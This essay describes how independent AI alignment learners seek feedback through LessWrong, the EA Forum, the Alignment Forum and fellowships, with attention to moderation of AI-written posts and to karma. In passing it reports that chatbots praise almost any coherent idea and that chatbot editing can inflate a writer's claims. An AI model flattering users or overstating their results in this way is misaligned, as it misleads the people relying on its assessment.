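# How unaffiliated learners of AI alignment get outside feedback on their work

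## What a lone learner needs from an outside reader

AI alignment research aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them. Most alignment researchers work at AI companies, universities, non-profits and government institutes, and they learn the craft largely from one another. Unaffiliated learners study or attempt alignment research without a lab, university group or employer to review their work. They can use online courses, published papers, code and small models that anyone can download, but it is much harder for them to find a colleague who will read a draft.

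A software engineer might spend her evenings on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. She picks a paper about training a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones. The probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. She repeats the experiment on a smaller open model, and her probe works, though less well than the original. After about sixty hours she has a code repository and an eight-page write-up, and she would like someone competent to look at her work.

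A lone learner has a few obvious places to look for feedback. LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning and AI where much informal alignment research first appears. The Alignment Forum is a narrower sister site where only approved members can post directly. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and has a lot of discussion about careers and funding in AI safety. Fellowships such as MATS, Pivotal and SPAR let selected applicants do research with a mentor for weeks or months. SPAR offered more than 130 projects for spring 2026, typically at 5 to 20 hours a week. The learner could also email a researcher, go to a conference, or join a chat server, reading group or hackathon. A few organisers, including AI Safety Support, have held events specifically for giving feedback.

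### What she cannot judge alone

The engineer doesn't know whether her question matters. That depends on where the subfield is heading, and published papers are a poor guide to it. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, warns in his guide for newcomers that he often sees beginners working on lines of research he thinks are no longer productive (Nanda (2025), *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*). His most recent example is small refinements to sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's activations into more readable parts, and he includes some of his own papers in the criticism. Someone who finds those papers later will see many others on the topic, but nothing to show that Nanda has lost interest in it.

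In the comments under the guide, a beginner asked how to tell, before running any experiments, whether a question breaks new ground or only confirms what everyone considers obvious. Nanda replied that this is a matter of research taste, the intuitions that researchers build up with experience, and that beginners should ignore it and learn how to do any research at all. That seems right for a first month, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to put another sixty hours into a follow-up project.

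Learners can now more easily check whether somebody has already answered their question, because language models have become good at searching the literature. Nanda tells newcomers that they have much less excuse for repeating old work. A search will still miss experiments that people ran but never wrote up.

Her probe scored lower than the original, and she can't be sure why. The effect may be weaker in small models, she may have a bug, or her false statements may happen to be shorter than her true ones and the probe is picking up length. She has tested the explanations she thought of, but she may have missed others. Her programming job has prepared her poorly for this, since a broken program usually fails a test within minutes. *A model of research skill*, an essay based on interviews with researchers, makes the same comparison: feedback seems worse in research than in programming, which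 makes research harder to learn. Nanda adds that novices often become confident in a research direction well before they learn to drop bad ones.

A lone learner also can't easily judge whether to carry on with a project. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Some advice on independent research*, drew on about a year of doing such research alongside a PhD. He points out that in an ordinary research job a supervisor might urge you to drop a failing project, while alone you have to decide that yourself, and often do so too late. He also describes how he thinks a solo project goes by default. The researcher hits obstacles, keeps narrowing the question, and publishes something unfinished as the money runs out. Readers are kind about the effort, but nobody in his account tells the researcher whether the project was a good idea. The researcher feels dissatisfied and moves on to other things.

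A lone learner can't rely on her own estimate of her ability, because people are rather bad at judging their own abilities. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) pooled 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with test scores, grades or supervisors' ratings. The average correlation was .29, with individual meta-analyses ranging from .09 to .63. If both quantities roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of .29 means that when you pick two people at random, the one who rates herself higher is the better one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was weaker when the task was unfamiliar or complex, or when its scoring was subjective, and a first attempt at interpretability research is all of these.

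*The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, another meta-analysis, reports a similar correlation of .32. The weakest quarter of performers placed themselves about 37 percentile points too high, and the strongest quarter about 20 points too low. Some of this error is statistical. When self-estimates track performance so loosely, weak performers will on average guess too high and strong ones too low, and a correlation of .32 would by itself produce errors of roughly 25 points each way. The rest reflects a modest general tendency to overrate oneself. The engineer can't tell how to correct her self-estimate, because the right correction depends on how strong a performer she is, which is what she is trying to find out. Calibration, meaning bringing one's estimate of one's own ability into line with the evidence, therefore requires evidence from a source other than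 her own judgment.

The standard exercises for building judgment assume that the learner can get outside feedback. The first exercise in *Research Taste Exercises*, by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, is to list research ideas and have a mentor you respect rate them.

### Why colleagues answer and strangers mostly don't

The engineer gets plenty of feedback at work. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied software engineers at a large American online retailer, where colleagues had to review every change before it could be merged into the live code. Each change typically had two reviewers, one from the engineer's own team and one who knew that part of the code. Engineers received an average of 6.5 comments per change, of about 16 words each, and in 70% of reviews the reviewer had been at the firm longer than the engineer who wrote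 the change.

The firm did not pay anyone to write long comments. Reviewers wrote them mainly because of norms and managers' expectations, which the firm had good reason to maintain because it would have to keep working with the code. Reciprocity probably helps too. Engineers in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) said they felt they owed constructive engagement to a peer who had put time into reviewing their work. The reviews in that study were separate from the participants' real jobs, so it is stronger evidence of what engineers believe they owe than of what they do under a deadline. A colleague who comments can expect the author to read and act on the comment, and she can expect to need a review herself next week.

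Even so, feedback between colleagues is easily lost. Emanuel and colleagues used the office closures of 2020 to compare teams that had sat together with teams split across two buildings, and estimated that sitting near teammates raised feedback by 18.3%. Being a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback as much as being several states apart. The comments that disappeared when the offices closed were disproportionately the helpful and well-reasoned ones. Giving feedback also takes time, and experienced engineers, who gave the most, wrote less code when they sat near their colleagues.

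An engineer who works alone has to ask a stranger to read an eight-page write-up. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a headcount posted on LessWrong, puts technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022. If each of them gave strangers one hour a week, and a careful reading of the engineer's text and code took three hours, the field could read 200 write-ups a week. The real capacity is probably lower, because only some of those people know the literature on probes, some are beginners themselves, and an hour a week is generous from someone who gets nothing for it. An outside reader also has less reason to help than a colleague, who might inherit the code or have a manager who expects the review.

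A researcher also can't tell whether a stranger's replication deserves three hours until she has spent a fair part of them on it, so she relies on things she can check quickly, such as the first paragraph, the author's earlier work, or a recommendation from someone she trusts. An unaffiliated learner has little of this to offer, and good work from an unknown author can go unread for reasons that have little to do with the work.

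Hobbhahn advises learners to ask a smaller question. Before starting, they should write two or three pages on the goal, the planned steps and the related research, then find someone willing to look. They should expect to learn only whether a more senior person thinks the project is worthwhile and feasible for one person. Learners who ask too early get feedback they could have given themselves, while those who ask too late may have wasted weeks on a plan that a senior reader would have stopped. By that standard, the engineer is late. Sixty hours ago she could have asked "is this probe worth replicating on a small model?", and a busy person could have answered in two minutes.

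### Critique and verdict

Outside readers give two kinds of feedback. A critique identifies a particular flaw, gap or next step, such as "your true statements are longer than your false ones, so match the lengths and run it again." A verdict, such as a declined application or the vote total under a forum post, only rates the work or the person.

For improving the work, critique is probably worth far more. The best evidence comes from classrooms. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, combined 435 studies of feedback and learning and sorted some of the effects by how much information the feedback carried. They measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome:

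| Kind of feedback | Average effect | Share of the no-feedback group that the average recipient would beat |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment only | 0.24 | about 59% |
| Right or wrong, with the correct answer | 0.46 | about 68% |
| Also covers how the learner works and monitors the work | 0.99 | about 84% |

The last column converts the effects assuming scores follow a bell curve. Across all kinds of feedback, 17% of the effects were negative. For motivation, 21% were negative, and 86% of the interventions that produced those negative effects were bare rewards or punishments.

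These numbers are limited evidence here because the median study dates from 1985, the top category is based on 42 effects, and a pupil's gold star is only loosely comparable to a fellowship rejection. Still, the ordering is what one would expect, since "declined" doesn't tell the engineer what to fix.

A verdict can show a learner how she compares with other people attempting the same thing, which a critique often can't. Ten detailed comments on her controls may leave her with no idea whether she is any good by that standard, but an acceptance from a programme that turns most people away is some evidence that she is. She needs both kinds of feedback, for different purposes, and a route that supplies one may be useless for the other.

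### How to compare the routes

Five quantities matter for any route to a reader:

- The response rate, meaning the share of requests that get any substantive answer. "Looks interesting, good luck!" doesn't count.
- The reader's expertise, which has to match the question. A fellow beginner can spot a confusing graph but probably doesn't know that specialists gave up on the topic last year.
- The specificity of the answer, from a bare yes or no up to a named flaw with a suggested fix.
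- The delay. A critique that arrives after three months may find the engineer deep into the sequel it would have talked her out of.
- The learner's own cost in hours, including the time spent preparing something that another person can read.

The usefulness of feedback doesn't depend only on the reader's expertise. Wisniewski and colleagues found a large average effect, 0.85, for feedback between students, although it comes from only eight studies.

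The first and last quantities together give the hours spent per reply, which is the time one request takes divided by the response rate. If a careful email takes two hours and one in ten gets a real reply, each reply takes twenty hours of work. If an evening with a reading group takes three hours and always produces comments, each set of comments takes three. The emailed reply might still be worth the extra time if it comes from the person who invented the method. Workplace code review does well on nearly every measure, because a reply is compulsory, the reader knows the code, and asking takes almost no time. No route open to strangers comes close to it on all of these measures.

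### How much a silence or a refusal should change her mind

Suppose the engineer emails her write-up to a researcher and gets no reply. How strongly this suggests that the work is bad depends on how often good work also gets no reply. She can work this out with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an outcome if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. She multiplies her earlier odds that the work is bad by this ratio to get her new odds.

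odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(outcome if the claim is true) ÷ P(outcome if the claim is false)

Suppose a learner thinks there is a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that her replication is good enough for a specialist to build on. She sends it to a researcher who ignores 80% of good write-ups from strangers and 95% of weak ones. These numbers are invented, though for some fellowships, admissions data allow better guesses. If the researcher doesn't reply, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, and her estimate falls only to 22%, so she has learned almost nothing. A substantive reply would have had a ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.05, or 4, and raised her estimate to 57%.

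A refusal from someone who has read the work is stronger evidence than silence. If such a reader turns down 40% of good write-ups and 90% of weak ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.44, and the estimated chance that her write-up is good drops to 13%. That should worry her a little, but it is far from proof that the write-up is weak.

If she gets ten silences, multiplying by 0.84 for each one would push her below 6%. But that calculation is only valid if the ten outcomes are independent given the quality of the work, and they rarely are. If she sent everyone the same email with a vague subject line, whatever put off the first researcher probably put off the other nine, so ten silences may be little more evidence about the replication than one. She would learn more by rewriting the email or trying a different kind of reader than by sending the same email an eleventh time.

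## How forums screen a newcomer's first post

The engineer could post her write-up on LessWrong, where it could reach hundreds of people who know the field. But a first post has to pass an automated check for AI-written text and then a moderator's review before it appears on the site, and most newcomers fail one or the other.

### From submission to decision

When a newcomer submits a first post, software scores the text for signs that a language model wrote it. If the score is above a threshold, the site rejects the post automatically. LessWrong announced in March 2026 that it was lowering the threshold but did not give a number.

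If the text passes, a LessWrong moderator looks at it before anyone else can see it, and publishes or rejects it. To reject a post, the moderator usually ticks one or more standard reasons, each of which sends the author a prewritten explanation. Moderators can add a personal note. Rejected posts go into a public log with the reasons beside them. The team reviews new users most mornings but sometimes postpones this, so an author will probably hear back within a few days.

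Until 2023, moderators published many weak first posts and left readers to vote them down. *LW moderation* (2023) describes a scale on which level 0 is spam, level 1 is anything written by a human, level 2 is fairly well written or at least earnest, level 3 isn't obviously wrong or confused, level 4 goes beyond introductory questions, and level 5 is new and interesting. Moderators had been approving everything from level 2 up, including posts they thought were bad. They were now considering a bar anywhere from level 3 to level 5, depending on how many newcomers were arriving. A write-up that would pass in a quiet year might therefore be rejected in a busy one.

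The moderators argued in LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* that this should make newcomers less afraid to post, because a weak first post used to collect downvotes from many strangers, whereas now the worst outcome is some feedback from the team. Newcomers can also read the log to see what the team rejects, and the moderators suspected that anyone worried enough to check probably met the standard. The point about downvotes still seems right to me. The promise of feedback is less reliable now because the team handles far more submissions.

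An author who disagrees with the decision can message the moderators, raise the case in the monthly open thread, or write a post about moderation policy. Someone whose text looks machine-written has to convince the moderators that she is a real person, and even then they may not publish the post.

### What a rejection notice is worth

The 2023 announcement listed some of the standard reasons. They vary a lot in how much they help someone fix a post:

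| Standard reason | What LessWrong tells the author | Critique or verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality or introductory AI content | The bar for AI posts is high, so read the introductory material | Verdict |
| Ignores earlier discussion | Search the site, link to what you are answering, or ask in an open thread | Critique if the moderator names the discussion |
| Missing rationality basics | Define terms, focus on predictions, express uncertainty in numbers | Mostly verdict |
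| Unclear introduction | Put the main point, and ideally the strongest argument for it, in the first couple of paragraphs | Critique |
| Muddled reasoning | A menu of possible faults, such as strange premises, and advice to read more | Verdict unless a note identifies the faulty step |
| Off-topic copy of a blog post | Add an introduction for LessWrong readers, or rewrite it to be less rhetorical | Critique |
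| Gratuitously offensive | Little beyond "c'mon" | Verdict |

Even the useful reasons are prewritten. The engineer could learn from "Unclear introduction" which part of her post to rewrite, but she would need a personal note to learn that her true statements are longer than her false ones. The moderators said in 2023 that they often wrote such notes.

Most rejections now seem to be about AI-written text, a reason that the 2023 list didn't include. In mid-2025, LessWrong's *Moderation Log* showed ten recently rejected posts. Moderators had rejected seven as generated by a language model or heavily reliant on one, and another because it wasn't obviously written by a human. The remaining two were "difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags". Moderators rejected one of the seven even though its author had stated in an opening note that a human wrote the post, that ChatGPT was used for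 editing and summarising, and that all the core arguments were the author's own.

The rejection notice can be very short. *Is intelligence a process rather than an entity*, a page of emoji-studded bullet points, got one sentence about the high bar for new users and the words "LLM-generated content". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Anyone can still read the rejected post. An author who gets a notice like this learns how the writing was judged, but not whether the idea was any good.

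### How many people are in the queue

In mid-2025 the moderator Raemon reported in *Raemon's Shortform*, his running thread of notes, that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent" or "recursive" process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. The text usually looked AI-generated, and the evidence usually came from a model that the user had prompted into playing a newly conscious AI. He then corrected himself because a colleague's table put the average, which had once been below 1 a day, closer to 8.

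Raemon recalled having about 30 new users to process on a typical morning, and quite often 60, partly because the team let them pile up. He thought the moderators rejected more than half, and probably more than three quarters, as low-effort AI text. These are rough impressions, but anyone can check them against the public log. For comparison, one user counted 507 posts on the whole site in February 2026, or about 18 a day.

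Some of the many submissions seem to arrive because chatbots recommend LessWrong. A reader spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish this sort of discovery, and all of them listed the site. At Raemon's request, a volunteer wrote an explainer for people who believe they have awakened a chatbot or made a breakthrough with one. Its main advice to rejected authors is to rewrite the idea without AI help, starting with a few sentences, and test it on other people, because a chatbot will praise almost anything coherent.

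About eight months later, Raemon noticed fewer awakenings and more people who had spent months with ChatGPT on home experiments in interpretability, removing parts of a model or altering its activations to see what happened. Their posts sounded plausible at a glance but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting or how it related to anything people on the site were discussing. The posters often added that they weren't machine learning experts and had degrees in other fields, but had made a good-faith effort to check the work. Raemon found these posts annoying to judge, and the team disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate.

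The engineer did spend sixty hours on a home interpretability experiment, and she isn't an expert. But an honest, modest introduction saying so would look a lot like the posts that moderators are learning to distrust.

Moderators also can't give a newcomer's post much time. One moderator estimated that about a dozen obviously AI-written posts take 5 to 15 minutes a day, or roughly 25 to 75 seconds each. A post that doesn't look AI-written should get longer, but a moderator will judge that from the opening.

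### What LessWrong counts as AI writing

In March 2025 LessWrong asked authors who used AI for writing assistance to spend at least one minute per 50 words (80 minutes for a 4,000-word write-up), include nothing they hadn't verified, and avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. A year later the moderators conceded that the style condition had amounted to a ban on AI text. They had enforced it fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on everyone else.

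The March 2026 policy replaced these guidelines with a definition. "LLM output" means any of the following:

- text that an LLM wrote entirely
- text that a person wrote and an LLM then substantially edited or revised
- text that an LLM wrote and a person then edited or revised.

Human text that an LLM has only lightly edited doesn't count as LLM-written. Neither does text that uses facts, arguments or examples found with an LLM's help, as long as the author wrote it without borrowing the model's language. Code is also exempt, so an engineer can have an AI write her whole training script.

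The policy explains "substantially" only in a footnote: "We'll know it when we see it." In the comments, Oliver Habryka, one of the site's administrators, said that changing a few scattered sentences is fine, but rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs isn't. Borrowing language means copying whole phrases, such as the headings chatbots often write. Picking up a useful term from a chatbot is allowed.

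LessWrong requires users to put LLM output in a content block, which shows the model's name and uses a different typeface, or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. Its LLM detector ignores text inside the blocks. Automatic rejection for text outside them now also applies to approved users, whose posts normally go live without review.

The blocks are of little use to a newcomer, because moderators warn that they are unlikely to approve a first post that is mostly blocks. A note on the older policy page, which now links to the new one, forbids first-time writers from using any AI text output. The engineer should follow the stricter rule.

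### Why the moderators care who wrote the sentence

The moderators' reasoning starts from an essay arguing that LLM text isn't testimony. Readers take a post's sentences as reports of what the writer believes and how firmly, and they expect to be able to ask why. If a model wrote a sentence, the writer may reread it and find that she isn't that confident. Editing by a model carries the same risk, because it adds qualifiers and swaps words in ways that change the meaning without the author noticing.

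Suppose the engineer writes that her probe "beat chance on my test set", and a chatbot rewrites this as "reliably detects truth". A specialist then spends ten minutes explaining why the second claim doesn't follow from her data. The criticism is correct, but she never believed the claim, so she learns nothing about her own reasoning. For someone who posts to get feedback, I think this is a better argument for the policy than the quality of the site.

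Raemon thinks an author who posts a sentence implicitly vouches that it is interesting and belongs in the conversation, and that this matters more than whether a sentence beginning with "I" is true. Another user added that writing something yourself shows that you put in work, and that AI makes this much easier to fake.

### Objections from people who draft with AI

Neel Nanda was among the first to object to the rules. He often dictates a rough draft, gives Gemini the recording and samples of his past writing, and edits the result. He thought the rules would have required him to mark several of his popular posts, including his guide for newcomers, as LLM output. He expected readers to take the label as a sign of slop, and said he would have either broken the policy or published elsewhere. He suggested that authors instead tag each post with its level of AI involvement, or declare that they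 stand by the text as if they had written it themselves.

Habryka, a moderator, said he hadn't had transcription in mind when considering the policy, and that it was fine if the editing afterwards was light. Nanda's posts had all scored zero on the site's detector anyway. The moderators still wouldn't accept an author's declaration, because the new users who post slop every day make the same one and established users also misjudge how much of a text is still theirs. An author who has used AI more heavily and stands behind every line can ask the team for an exemption before publishing.

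I think the moderators are right about declarations, since one author in the log put a disclaimer at the top of a post that was rejected. But the exemption will mostly help people like Nanda, because his record gives a moderator a reason to believe him and the engineer doesn't have one.

Other critics think the policy targets the wrong problem. One commenter cared much more about whether a model had supplied the facts than the words. Another pointed to a post about solar storms that its author had researched with LLM help and moderators had selected for promotion. A reader later showed it to an expert, who judged the plasma physics mostly wrong. The moderator who had defended the post tentatively accepted that it contained more errors than he would have liked, but thought its main thesis survived and that the complaints about LLM research missed the point. A detector for AI prose can't catch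 errors like these, and a moderator skimming a queue probably won't either.

Detectors can also flag human writing as AI-generated. One newcomer ran his own papers through two commercial detectors, and three of the papers, all written without AI, were rated 55% to 70% likely to be machine-written. LessWrong's moderators refer to a different detector, Pangram, and nobody in these discussions gives an error rate for the site's own pipeline. Moderators would have trouble noticing the mistakes of even a fairly good detector. Suppose 30 newcomers post each morning and 22 of them submit AI text. If the detector catches all 22 but also flags 5% of the 8 honest newcomers, it would wrongly reject one honest author every two and a half days on average, alongside about 55 correct rejections. About 98% of its rejections would be correct, and to the moderators, the wrongly rejected author would look like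 everyone else who insists they wrote their post themselves.

If the screen wrongly flags the engineer's post, she should appeal, but she shouldn't change her opinion of the research. The chance of a false alarm depends on her prose style and hardly at all on whether her probe results are sound, so it is almost no evidence that the work is weak.

### The EA Forum labels posts instead

The EA Forum (2026) adopted a more lenient approach when it revised its policy on 3 July. It runs posts through Pangram and shows readers one of three labels, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". Posts with low scores get no label, and the moderators set the boundaries so that these include some posts with a little AI text. Authors who disagree with a label can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation.

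An earlier version of the policy had relied on authors to disclose their use of AI. This failed because people who had only used AI for research added needless warnings, while others put a line at the top of low-effort generated posts claiming to have edited them substantially. The moderators had been privately checking posts with Pangram and found it remarkably accurate, although they had no independent record of who had written what. A year earlier, a moderator commenting on LessWrong's 2025 policy had thought that telling AI text from human text might stop working within months.

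The EA Forum's moderators considered banning generated text but decided against it, because some writers find LLMs very helpful and some readers don't mind. They also decided against leaving everything to votes, because a generated post can look worth reading, and readers may spend several minutes on it before finding that it contains only two bullet points' worth of ideas. They do move bad posts off the front page. A newcomer can therefore publish an AI-drafted post there that LessWrong would refuse, though some people will skip it when they see the label. One commenter on the policy said he probably wouldn't read a post if an LLM had written half the words.

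Some readers want the forum to go much further. One daily reader complained of finding 15 to 20 new posts a day, mostly long, vaguely titled essays from new accounts, and most of them fully AI-generated. He wanted to give real newcomers a chance but couldn't find them among the rest. He asked the moderators to delete the AI-generated posts, or at least to show the label in the post list so he could skip them. The head of the team that runs the forum replied that people use LLMs in good ways as well as bad, citing two authors who had talked their ideas through aloud and had a model turn them into a strong post.

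Authors who draft with AI meet this hostility. In *midtermist12's quick takes*, midtermist12, who had a full-time job and otherwise wouldn't have written the post, described using AI to develop, structure and draft it while choosing what to keep at each step. Readers who suspected AI criticised the tone and demanded comprehensive counterarguments, which midtermist12 thought they wouldn't have asked of an equally provocative post that sounded human. Unaffiliated learners with day jobs face the same problem. But readers' suspicion is also a reason for them to write the post themselves, because a reader looking for signs of AI isn't checking their experimental controls.

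### How the engineer should open her post

A newcomer's first draft might begin, "I'm a software engineer, not an ML expert, but over the past few months I've been exploring how language models represent truth." This opening is honest, but it closely matches Raemon's description and delays the result.

Before posting, she should run the control for sentence length, since that is the first thing a specialist would ask about. Then she could open like this, with invented numbers:

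> Linear probes can separate true statements from false ones in large language models. I repeated the original experiment on a model with 1 billion parameters, and the probe reached 78% accuracy instead of 91%. When I matched the true and false statements for length, accuracy fell to 70%, so part of the signal was sentence length. Anyone using these probes on small models should run this control first.

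A moderator can see within twenty seconds what she did, what she found, and who might want to know. The words "original experiment" should link to the paper, and the next paragraph should link to one or two LessWrong posts about similar probes and explain how her result bears on them. This addresses both the standard complaint about ignoring earlier discussion and Raemon's complaint about experiments with no stated point. Her lack of credentials can wait until the limitations section, if she mentions it at all.

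The post should also be much shorter than her eight pages. LessWrong advises newcomers to start with something short, so that they don't write thousands of words before learning of a serious problem. Perhaps 800 words would be enough, with a link to the code and the full write-up. If she isn't sure anyone wants the result, she can ask in an open thread first, which takes ten minutes.

A newcomer can still use a chatbot as a critic. Habryka's colleagues built a feature that lets an AI comment on a draft, and one moderator thought that serious writers who don't collect suggestions this way are arguably making a mistake. She should type any changes herself. She can check how the prose might score by pasting it into a draft on the EA Forum, saving it and waiting a few seconds for the label. A text that gets no label there could still fail on LessWrong, because the two sites set their own thresholds,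 but if her own writing is labelled "Mostly AI-written", it would be useful to know before she submits it.

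## What votes and comments tell an author

If the moderators approve the engineer's 800-word post, readers can vote on it, comment on it or scroll past it. Their votes partly decide how many other people see it.

### How votes add up

LessWrong users cast a normal vote with one click and a strong vote by holding the button down. A vote's weight depends on the voter's karma, the score she has built up from other people's votes on her own posts and comments. These are some of the weights that jimrandomh and others list on the site's page about voting:

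| Voter's karma | Points for a normal vote | Points for a strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page lists the same weights as LessWrong's. One strong upvote from someone with 10,000 karma counts as much as nine ordinary upvotes from new users. If the engineer's post has 11 points, it could have ordinary upvotes from eleven newcomers, or a strong upvote from one veteran and an ordinary upvote from another. A contributor to LessWrong's *Vote strength* page recalled that the site weights votes partly to stop waves of new users from overwhelming its culture.

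Karma also affects how long a post stays on the home page. A post with few early votes probably drops off the page before most interested readers visit the site. One author suspected this had happened to a long piece of his because he posted it at the wrong time of day. Readers can also choose to see more or less of a topic, and several regulars said in 2023 that they had hidden AI posts altogether. The engineer loses little from this, since those readers probably couldn't have checked her probe. A bigger problem for her is that another reader, seeing so many poor posts, had started to skim and to read less by new authors.

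### What a score measures

LessWrong's guide for new users tells people to upvote what they want to see more of. They can record agreement separately on comments, but the guide describes no such option for posts. A post's score can therefore reflect agreement, interest in the subject and the author's reputation as well as approval of the work.

In *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, a 2019 discussion, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah described a series of posts he had written. The third chapter contained the view he wanted to get across, and the first two were meant to persuade readers who started from different assumptions. The third chapter got fewer upvotes than most of the posts in the first two, but that doesn't show it was the weakest part.

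A post's score also depends on its subject. In *Forum karma overrates some posts*, on the EA Forum, one user proposed counting a 6-point vote as 4 points on posts about the community and as 9 on subjects that get too few votes. The user worried that authors treat karma as feedback on which contributions people value. Other readers may also influence how people vote. Gwern tested whether the first comment under an article shifts its score in *LW anchoring experiment* and found a medium-to-large effect, but the data didn't fit the assumptions of the analysis, so the effect may not be real.

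Comments can show an author that readers misunderstood a post, which a vote total can't. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, adamShimi (2021) asked which Alignment Forum posts deserved a careful review. Jsevillamol, who replied, had co-written a post arguing that quantum computing was not a useful avenue for alignment, but people kept asking him afterwards why he thought it was useful. He knew from their questions that the explanation had gone wrong, and he wanted a reviewer to tell him where.

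Comments on LessWrong don't always address the details, though. In *Review AI alignment posts*, a later appeal for reviewers, Shah predicted that reviewers would mostly repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing. Another participant thought forum discussion had plenty of these disagreements and not much about methods. The engineer might get twenty comments on whether linear probes are worth pursuing and none on sentence length. Those comments would still help with her question about where the subfield is heading, if the commenters know.

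### When nobody comments

Most readers don't comment. An answer to *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters* put LessWrong's weekly traffic at about 40,000 logged-out users, 4,000 logged-in users and 400 commenters, who wrote 1,000 to 2,000 comments. At the February 2026 rate of about 127 posts a week, that would be 8 to 16 comments per post. The traffic figures may be from a different year, though, and a typical post probably gets fewer comments because a few popular threads get a large share of them.

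No one seems to have published the share of posts that get no comments. *History of LessWrong*, a collection of graphs with downloadable data, covers comments per post but is long out of date.

Established authors also get little or no feedback on some posts. Charlie Steiner told adamShimi that he had never had any feedback on a post he still found fairly interesting. Gordon Seidoh Worley summarised one of his own published papers, but few people engaged with his method. He couldn't tell whether the others disagreed with it, thought it too obvious, or had some other reason for not engaging.

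The engineer would have even more possible explanations. Her post may have left the home page too quickly, or its opening may not have made her finding clear. Perhaps only a few dozen people work on probes in small models, and none of them looked that day. The work may be poor. It may also be good, because a specialist has little to add to a sound, modest replication with no visible mistake to correct.

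How much an author can learn from a lack of comments depends on how many qualified people read the post, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 people could judge the post properly, and each has a 10% chance of opening it. Someone who opens it comments 10% of the time if the work is good and 5% of the time if it is weak. The chance that none of the 20 comments is then 82% for good work and 90% for weak work, a likelihood ratio of about 0.90. If the author was 25% confident that the work was good, she should lower that to 23%. If she knew that all 20 had opened the post, the ratio would be 0.34, and her confidence should fall to 10%.

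An author usually can't know where readers stop reading. One LessWrong author's top request in 2023 was a graph showing this, because he had no direct way to find out.

### Promotion to the Alignment Forum

The people best able to judge a learner's LessWrong post may be reading the Alignment Forum instead. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, puts membership at about 50 to 100 people. Everything on the forum also appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post reaches the forum only if a member or an administrator promotes it. The post's author can then reply to comments there.

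Non-members can also submit work directly to the AI Alignment Forum. Under the terms shown when they submit, they should get a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation if the work is rejected. LessWrong publishes the piece in the meantime, although a newcomer's first post would presumably still have to pass its review. Someone whose post is already on LessWrong can use the site's chat button or email to ask the team to consider it.

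The standard for promotion is vague. According to the FAQ, any thought that you would raise with a colleague in your lab is welcome. The FAQ also reports a survey in which 34 early users rated how often they wanted to see each kind of content, on a scale of 1 to 5. New machine-learning work on alignment scored 4.2, clearer explanations of earlier research scored 3.7, and typical forecasting scored 2.2. A replication with a new control probably falls between the first two.

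The queue dates from August 2021 and followed a public complaint. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021) objected that outsiders could only post on LessWrong and hope, with no stated criteria and no way to appeal. Its writer, a PhD student working on interpretability, had applied for membership three times and never heard back. He learned how the forum chose its members only because his co-author, Owen Shen, knew a moderator. When their review of 70 papers appeared on the forum, he couldn't answer comments on it.

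An administrator apologised and said that the last problem was a bug. He explained that the team used applications to inform its occasional rounds of invitations and didn't reply to applicants. Members can promote other people's work, so the team was choosing curators more than authors. Almost all the researchers the team had consulted said they wouldn't take part in an open forum. He also resisted the idea of a submission queue, because authors would wait days for a response and explaining every rejection would take two or three full-time staff.

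The forum then built a queue that deals with the delay by publishing posts on LessWrong immediately, and limits the work of reviewing by promising only a one-sentence explanation. This answered the complaint that authors had no way to apply for promotion and got no reasons. The criteria didn't become much clearer, though, and promotion outside the queue seems fairly arbitrary. One member admitted that he promoted posts haphazardly and wasn't sure he had ever promoted one he hadn't known about before it was published. The engineer can therefore infer almost nothing if nobody promotes her post.

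Asking doesn't always work either. *Issue with AI alignment*, a 2023 account, describes how its author messaged a moderator through the chat button until the conversation stopped, emailed the team without getting an answer, and finally tried the open thread. The three-day promise may be optimistic, since an administrator had already conceded, in the comments under the appeal for reviewers, that he had been neglecting the forum's design for quite a while.

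### Why researchers stay out of the comments

The 2019 discussion began after a research retreat, where its author found that the vast majority of the alignment researchers present rarely or never posted or commented on either site. He hadn't had time to ask them why, so he guessed at reasons such as harsh criticism, downvotes and the effort of writing. Several researchers then gave their own reasons.

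Researchers repeatedly mentioned the time that commenting takes. Shah moved one argument from the comments to private messages and estimated that he and the other researcher reached a shared understanding about five times faster. In private he could state something without justifying it and explain only the points they disagreed on. Another researcher avoided quick comments because they would contain mistakes that people forgive in conversation but not in writing.

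Others disliked how the sites affected their thinking. One didn't want karma to shift his research taste towards LessWrong's average, which he didn't rate highly. He also thought that badges and separate karma for Alignment Forum members encouraged people to think about status. Shah's main objection was that few people there shared his assumptions. He expected some critical comments to be useless to him but felt obliged to answer them.

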